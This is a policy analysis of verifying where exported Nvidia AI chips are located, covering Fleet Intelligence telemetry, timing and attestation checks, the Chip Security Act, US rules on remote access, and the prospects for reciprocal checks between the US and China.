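Nvidia's announcement of the May release does not mention reply times. The dashboard groups servers by the physical or cloud location in which the operator enrolled them. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from telemetry (the agent's readings) and network delay. Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify product locations for export compliance but has not explained how it will verify them during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

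How easily an operator could cheat depends on the missing detail. If the agent, rather than the GPU, answers the timed messages, a GPU in Shenzhen could pass the check by sending its daily signature through a relay in Malaysia.

The operator sees the results first and can ask for email or Slack alerts when something goes wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. BIS apparently has no continuous feed either, since The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes customers providing location information for US government audits. In the previous section's example of 100,000 chips, the verifier learned of most diversions within two weeks because it received the alarms. If the alarms go to the operator instead, the government may not learn of a diversion until the next audit.

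### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia first applied pressure in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, cloud companies there had to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which gave companies good reason to enroll, though they could decline if they didn't want the status.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that products remained where they were allowed to be (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). This makes the arrangement a hybrid of software and on-site checks, although Nvidia has not published how often it visits,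 how it chooses sites or what its staff examine there.

Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, and no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid. Nvidia could stop selling to a neocloud that refused, but Megaspeed's imports after Nvidia cut it off suggest that such a company could still get chips.

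The requirement also depends on Nvidia knowing who has its chips. At the Senate hearing three days later, Huang said smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reports. A neocloud that buys from Nvidia or one of its partners may feel obliged to install the agent, but a shell company that buys through two resellers has made no promise to Nvidia, which may not know the company exists.

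### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia did not say how many GPUs the requirement could apply to. Without that total, nobody outside the company can work out what share Fleet Intelligence covers.

There also seems to be no published count of Nvidia's data center chips outside the United States. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which includes other makers' chips and those in American data centers. Fleet Intelligence covers about 0.5 percent of that total. If only a tenth of those chips were Nvidia chips abroad, and every chip the service covers were among them, it would still cover only about 5 percent of Nvidia's chips abroad. The real share is probably lower, because at least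 one early user, Lambda, is an American company.

Single export approvals can be almost as large. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, or up to 70,000 in total.

### A deployment among willing customers

Coverage of 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that a chip maker can put monitoring software on many chips already in service, without new hardware, and can run attestation every day on the newer ones. It is also evidence that companies will install the software if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server builder with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

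As TecnoAndroid points out, the number of GPUs covered shows how widely the software is used, not how well it works against diversion. Until November, most of the companies that installed it wanted better maintenance or closer relations with Nvidia, so they had no reason to write a false agent, relay signatures or look for flaws in the firmware.

A useful test would give an expert team full access to a data center with 1,000 chips and ask it to move 50 of the chips abroad without raising an alarm. The team should test Hopper and Blackwell chips separately, since signing is required only for Blackwells. No such test of Fleet Intelligence appears to be public, and Nvidia reported none in its announcement of the May release.

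Nvidia could more easily publish data on how often compliant chips stop reporting and for how long, and it could do so right away. The fleet calculation in the previous section had to assume both figures. A service that monitors 100,000 GPUs in near real time, and that Nvidia says gathers anonymous data on faults across all its users, should be able to measure them. A verifier could then work out how long to wait before raising an alarm and how many inspectors it would need to investigate the alarms.

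### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia itself requires the use of Fleet Intelligence, and it can change or drop that requirement. The Chip Security Act would make tracking exported chips a legal requirement. Under the bill as introduced in 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The bill did not specify a method, only that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

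Exporters would have to tell BIS about violations, such as someone disabling the tracking. This would address one weakness of the present arrangement, in which a chip that stops reporting may matter only to its operator. But the wording covers chips only when they move to another country or change hands, so chips already installed abroad would apparently need no tracking until their owner moved or sold them.

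The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By then, the bill also required chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion and required the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Lawmakers then tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already included the act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The version the House had passed lacked comparable restrictions on chip exports, so negotiators for the two chambers had to agree on whether to keep them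 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the final bill kept the 180-day deadline and became law by the end of December, the requirement would be due by about the end of June 2027.

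It is less clear whether an operator could submit to periodic physical audits instead of location checks. The draft House text of 2025 listed on-site audits and ping-based verification as alternatives. Eastland describes the December version as calling for a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests Congress still wants to allow more than one method. But "inventory monitoring" could mean inspectors counting chips twice a year or software reporting them every day. Commerce may have to settle this when it writes the detailed rules.

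The choice would greatly affect enforcement, because the combination in the previous section works only if the operator must accept both parts.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia was promoting Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology" after the hearing. It had been generally available for seven months by then.

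### Do export licenses require visits?

Nvidia's visits depend on its commercial relationship with the customer. An export license could give the government a stronger right to inspect, but the published conditions mostly concern security procedures and reports. According to Pietsch, Commerce made its approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. Commerce did not say whether officials would visit.

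A separate rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), covers sales to China itself. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips below certain limits on processing power and memory speed, including the H200. Conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and security procedures at the recipient. Testing before export confirms a chip's capabilities but doesn't show where the chip goes afterward. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

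3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a proposal that did include inspections. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, would go through a simplified process, and larger orders would need approval. Only buyers of 200,000 or more would face possible on-site inspections. The approvals for G42 and Humain were both far below that threshold.

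The rule that Commerce issued in November relies on licenses, records and reports, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions no inspections in its summary. The rule also abolishes the Data Center Validated End User authorization, a program that could have helped inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald had wanted BIS to extend the program's record-keeping duties.

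Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters using that exception must file monthly reports, a new source of data, giving the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. The National Law Review's list of what the reports must include does not mention serial numbers. BIS could learn from the reports that 8,000 chips had gone to a site near Kuala Lumpur, but it would need another record to tell whether the chips an inspector found there were the same ones.

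### Renting chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting one in another country, sending its data and programs over the internet, and downloading the finished model. At the hearing with Huang, Senator Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

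Renting was attractive partly because the rules on shipments allowed it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that earlier controls generally restricted sending advanced chips to China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but such companies could still rent capacity in foreign data centers. The January rule did not discourage renting. It allowed case-by-case review for some chips exported to China but kept a presumption of denial for a Chinese company's own data centers abroad.

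Suppose the company with 8,000 chips in Malaysia rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore firm that is secretly a front for a Chinese developer. The checks would give very different results than in a smuggling case.

| Check | 1,000 chips shipped to China | 1,000 chips rented to a front company |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Passes if the chips stay connected | Passes |
| Reply time | Late or missing | Normal |
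| Power and activity readings | Stop, unless the operator fakes or relays them | Look like those of any busy customer |
| Inspectors' count | 1,000 chips missing | Every chip present |
| Customer records | No help | Show the front company, not the developer |

The person using the chips remotely has broken the rule, and may be using a VPN to appear to be in Singapore. The chips themselves are where they should be, so a more accurate location check or more frequent visits to count them would not help.

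The operator may not know either. An honest operator can check who signed the contract, but if the customer uses confidential computing, the operator can't see whose model the job is training.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Commerce responded by adding conditions about renting to the sale of the chips. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect when BIS published it on November 19, 2026, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

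An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in certain listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

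TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays the same figure from the news site TechCrunch.

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about 39 days. Matching the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 would take them about five months. The rule therefore makes the largest rented training runs harder but does not affect many smaller ones.

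An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between connected buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their connections make them a single pool of computing power. But a developer might rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies and combine them using one of the newer training methods that need little communication. It is less clear how an exporter would notice this, because each company would see only its own share.

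The rule makes exporters do most of the checking. They have to obtain information about how a data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough of this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. A refusal therefore counts against the sale, which puts the exporter in a stronger position than Nvidia was in when it found Megaspeed's boxes closed.

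If a data center starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies after its chips are delivered, it needs authorization for those chips. Data centers that were doing so before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license. The rule also covers indirect help, such as renting to a customer elsewhere who trains a model for a Chinese company.

The controls include an exception for computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. Relying on the exception requires a filing with BIS, according to the National Law Review. Confirming that the chips were used only for this purpose would require establishing what they were computing, and most methods for doing that remotely are still at the research stage.

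BIS also maintains that part of this was already illegal. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says an older control always applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it advises companies that read the control more narrowly to disclose violations. Other parts may need firmer legal support. Martin reports that Nvidia has urged Congress to give the new rules a basis in statute. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. According to Kasanmascheff, it would let Commerce directly license remote access to chips where their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

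### Inspecting the customer list

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. Under such limits, inspectors would have to examine contracts, payments and access logs as well as servers.

Fleet Intelligence could help with one part of this because its agent already records how busy each chip is. If all 8,000 chips in the example were busy in March, but the operator's contracts and its own declared work explained only 7,000, then somebody was using 1,000 chips for undeclared work. Attestation does not sign these readings, so inspectors should check them against the site's electricity bills.

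A front company with a proper contract would pass that test. To find it, inspectors could sample the operator's work by chip-hours, choosing chips and times at random and asking who was renting each chip at that moment. A firm that rents 1,000 of the 8,000 chips accounts for 12.5 percent of the chip-hours, so the chance that at least one of 23 random draws leads to it is

1 − 0.875²³ ≈ 0.95

Choosing customers at random would be much less effective. If the operator had 400 customers, a sample of 23 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including the front company.

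Inspectors who reached the front company would still have to recognize it as one. As with replica servers, inspecting a larger sample would hardly help if the company's ownership papers were good enough to fool them.

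## Would operators and rival states accept remote checks?

An operator can end a remote check by unplugging a cable, so the method works only while the operator cooperates. Under export controls, the seller can make cooperation a condition of getting the chips. Between rival states, each side has to agree to let the other check it, and each will want to know what else the checks could be used for.

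### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against putting backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (which let someone other than the user turn a device off) in chips. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). His post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that controls hardwired into chips create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

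Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting communications that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could decrypt the communications using stored copies of the keys, a system called "key escrow". Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber adds that the government's access made users trust it less.

Hoefer extends the objection to location checks. He argues that any system for tracking chips would become a target for attackers and could reveal where sensitive data centers are.

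Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a timing check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the chip's owner would control the software, which could not stop the chip or read its work. The software would use the same authenticated channel as Nvidia's attestation service. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, needed special hardware and was designed to let the government read private messages.

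The supporters are mostly right about timing checks. A verifier needs only the chips' public keys, so someone who stole the verifier's files could not impersonate or control a chip, whereas the escrowed Clipper keys could be used to decrypt messages. Nvidia can already sign firmware for its chips, which is the most dangerous power anyone could have over them. A location check would still add code that may have bugs, and it would require an internet connection that some operators prefer not to have. They could reduce the risk from the connection by having their own server open it to the landmark server, so that their firewall never has to accept a connection from outside.

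The Action Fund overstates its case when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that impairs a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It would not stop a chip maker from adding a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law.

The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Reber had written "optional software features", and the omission matters because the bill would make some form of verification compulsory.

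### Nvidia's position in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence would change from optional to a condition of purchase for neoclouds outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date.

The software cannot turn a chip off, so Nvidia has not reversed its position on kill switches. But the role of consent has changed. In 2025, Reber defended monitoring that users had agreed to. Once the requirement takes effect, a cloud company in Malaysia could still refuse monitoring, but it might then have to do without Nvidia's chips.

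Recent changes at Nvidia may also worry foreign governments. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that the company is creating three senior posts, including a vice president for global intelligence and national security. According to Voltgrid News, the vice president's team will evaluate the national security risk of products, services and customers. Nvidia says the wider program will strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". American officials have reason to welcome this, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a sign that Nvidia is helping the US government watch its customers.

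Voltgrid News also notes that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive Fleet Intelligence data outside of audits, which operators would want to know when deciding how far to trust the software.

### The cost to honest operators

Hoefer argues that compliance would burden law-abiding companies but wouldn't stop smugglers, who already use shell companies and resellers. His point about false alarms is fair, because in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, honest operators had to explain about 12 alarms a week.

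Some operators are already complaining about the new rental rules. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the server builder with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but also said additional safeguards were good for weeding out bad actors.

Trade groups also say tracking would make American chips less competitive, and Transformer reports a related fear that governments would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The Action Fund replies that without tracking, the United States would have to block sales to whole regions with a smuggling risk, which would drive away more buyers. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either.

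Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They would have that reason to buy fewer American chips whether or not the chips could be tracked, so the low orders don't show whether China would accept remote checks.

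### What each check reveals

| Check | What the verifier learns | Main secret at risk |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips, the layout, the cabling and the staff | Network design |
| Timed, signed reply | A rough location, and that the chip is on | When a site is running |
| Attestation report | The chip's identity and its firmware and driver versions | Which machines have known flaws |
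| Fleet monitoring | Power use, temperature and activity | Size and timing of training runs |
| Record of workloads | Code and data, unless the auditor receives only a result | The model itself |

A timed reply reveals the least. The Action Fund says it would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km). At either precision, the verifier learns nothing new about where the building is if the operator has already declared the site.

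Power readings reveal much more. If a competitor saw that all 8,000 of a company's H100s had run at full power for 30 days, with their power use rising and falling together, it could guess that the company had trained one large model. From the number of chips and the time, it could estimate that the run took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Action Fund says that power patterns could reveal training schedules, and argues that location data is harmless by comparison because chip operators already collect power readings. But Fleet Intelligence also sends power and activity readings to Nvidia's cloud service, so the software that Nvidia plans to require reveals much more than the simple timing check that the Action Fund defends.

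A record of workloads could expose a company's training methods or, at a military site, what an army was trying to do. Operators would probably resist workload checks more than any others, although these are the most useful checks for a treaty that limits what chips compute.

Operators may prefer different checks. A commercial cloud company might rather send a daily signed reply than let inspectors open its servers. A military laboratory that keeps its machines off every outside network might prefer inspectors, because it can escort them, cover equipment and search them as they leave. It would worry about a permanent connection, even one that carried only a few bytes a day.

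### Ways to reveal less

A landmark server could report only whether a chip passed and then delete the measured time. For the data center in Kuala Lumpur, the verifier would learn that the chip had replied within 12 milliseconds, fast enough to rule out a location in China. The operator would still have to trust the landmark server to delete the time.

The operator can avoid relying on that promise by delaying its replies. If a chip could reply in 2 milliseconds, the operator could send every reply at 11 milliseconds instead. The reply would still pass the check, but at the speed of light in fiber it would show only that the chip was within 1,100 km, rather than within 200 km. This works only where the time limit leaves room for a delay. Near a restricted border, the limit might be 1 millisecond, so the operator would have to reveal a fairly precise location or fail the check.

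An attestation report can be cut down in a similar way. The verifier could check whether the firmware is recent enough instead of storing its version number. The verifier's files, if stolen, would then be less useful for finding machines to attack.

Hiding each chip's identity would be harder. A technique called a group signature lets a chip prove that it holds one of the registered keys without revealing which one. To stop one chip from replying for two, each could also send a pseudonym computed from its secret key and the date. The pseudonym would change only once a day, so the verifier could count 8,000 different pseudonyms each day but could not follow any chip from one day to the next.

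That privacy would make slow smuggling harder to detect. In the 100,000-chip example, the verifier caught the slow, careful smugglers by noticing that the same chips had stayed silent for 14 days. With daily pseudonyms, it would see only a count that varied a little, and the thefts could go unnoticed for months.

A state could also commit to the contents of its register while keeping them secret. It would combine each entry with a random number, hash the result and give the verifier the hashes. Without the random numbers, the verifier could test likely combinations of serial number and site until one matched a hash. Inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the state would reveal the corresponding entries, which it could not have changed since handing over the hashes. This method would protect the details of most machines, but not the list of sites. If a fleet were spread evenly over 20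 sites, revealing 60 random entries would disclose about 19 of the sites.

Keeping the data with companies is the simplest protection. The Action Fund says that under the Chip Security Act, companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits surveillance, but it lets a company that profits from its sales decide which evidence is credible. A rival state would gain little protection from having an American company hold the data instead of the US government.

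### How China has reacted

China objected to chips that report their location before the United States had required any to do so. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim, and Reber's statement followed within days.

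The timing suggests that American proposals helped cause the dispute. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese officials raised their questions after US discussions about putting backdoors and kill switches in Nvidia's chips. Transformer also links their concerns to the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers had introduced in May. A proposal to add a function to future chips doesn't show that chips already sold have it. The H20, a Hopper-generation chip, can probably sign messages, but a signature alone doesn't reveal the chip's location.

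China can also pressure Nvidia. Fortune reports that Chinese authorities had opened an antitrust investigation into the company's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and were asking whether complying with US export controls amounted to discrimination. A chip maker could therefore be penalized in China for running location checks for the US government.

By late 2026, China was objecting mainly to the export controls themselves. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules on remote access that the US Commerce Department announced on November 16. After Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China opposed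 turning economic, trade and technology issues into political and security ones. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos carried his remarks in *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026). The Chinese government does not appear to have commented publicly on Fleet Intelligence.

Chinese companies have been more practical and were willing to negotiate over conditions, at least through Nvidia. In early 2026, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions for selling AI chips to China with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments. Nvidia's top lawyer then passed on their position to US agencies, according to a congressional summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of their changes.

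### Who holds the keys?

Suppose China and the United States agreed to check each other's H100s by attestation. Nvidia would issue the certificates for both countries' chips, and it is subject to American law. If Washington secretly ordered it to certify 10,000 small devices as H100s, those devices could answer the checks from a declared data center in Virginia while the real H100s ran elsewhere. China could not do the same with its H100s, but if it used Chinese chips instead, Beijing could give their makers the same order.

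Each side therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the other side's keys. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could help, because they come from a chip's manufacturing flaws. Inspectors from each country could record the fingerprints of the other country's chips during a visit and keep the records at home. But nobody has shown that the method works on a large fleet of chips or can withstand attempts by a state's engineers to defeat it. Both sides could also trust separate equipment that they had examined together, such as sealed devices beside the chips.

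If chips needed a regular license to keep running and two rival governments both had to sign it, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing. If one signature were enough, each government could keep licensing its own chips while violating the agreement. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties, the two governments and an international body, would avoid both problems as long as neither government controlled that body. A state might still refuse to let the other government and the international body together shut down its computers, and it would almost certainly refuse for its military's computers.

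Location checks would be easier to make reciprocal because they don't give anyone control over a chip. China would need landmark servers near American data centers and the right to time the responses of chips there, just as the United States would in China. The Chip Security Act isn't a model for this because it concerns chips that leave the United States. American cloud companies might raise much the same objections to answering a Chinese server that Chinese officials raised about the H20.

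### When a state disconnects its chips

A government might disconnect its data centers because it was about to break an agreement, or because it feared a cyberattack. It would be most tempted to disconnect them in a crisis, when rival states would most want to know what those chips were doing.

The agreement would have to limit how long chips may stay out of contact. A single limit for all sites would work badly, because a large site can complete a prohibited training run much sooner than a small one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the draft's limit on training compute.

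For large sites, remote checks therefore need a backup that works without a connection. Power meters and cameras sealed by both sides could keep recording on site, and inspectors could collect the records later. If the state said it had switched the chips off for safety, the meters would show whether it had. If it also kept inspectors out, the other side would have to either assume it was breaking the agreement or wait. Export enforcement has an easier remedy, because a government can at least try to stop further sales to an operator whose chips stop reporting.

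### Does export enforcement make a treaty harder?

The same signed reply could help the United States keep chips away from China and help both governments check compliance with a joint limit. China has accepted neither use. It has good reason to dislike the first, because the United States imposes export controls without China's consent and offers no checks in return. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations between the two countries. Under a treaty that relied on Fleet Intelligence, China would have to trust a tool that an American company runs partly to enforce those curbs.

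On the other hand, export enforcement may produce evidence that a treaty would need, such as how often chips stop replying even though their owners are following the rules. It also gives engineers a reason to fix the software's weaknesses. Both sides could draw on that experience without using Nvidia's service. They could publish the timing method, run their own landmark servers and agree in advance not to use the results to enforce export controls. That last promise would be hard to verify, because each government would still know where the checks had located the other's chips.

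### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about verifying hardware. They agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026) and formally established it in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

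The US and China each published a description of their AI dialogue, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Otherwise the descriptions are nearly the same. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither description mentions inspections or checks on chips.

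On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods requires little verification, since each country can try the other's methods itself.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, Global Times reported. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave no details of how either side would check this. The methods for verifying chips would help little, because a chip's location does not show whether an officer approved an attack, and a record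 of its computations might not either.

The incident channel could be more useful for verification. If an agreement later included remote checks, a government could use the channel to explain within minutes why 10,000 chips had stopped responding, and to invite inspectors before the other side drew its own conclusions. The presidents may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which AsiaOne reports is due to be their fourth meeting this year.
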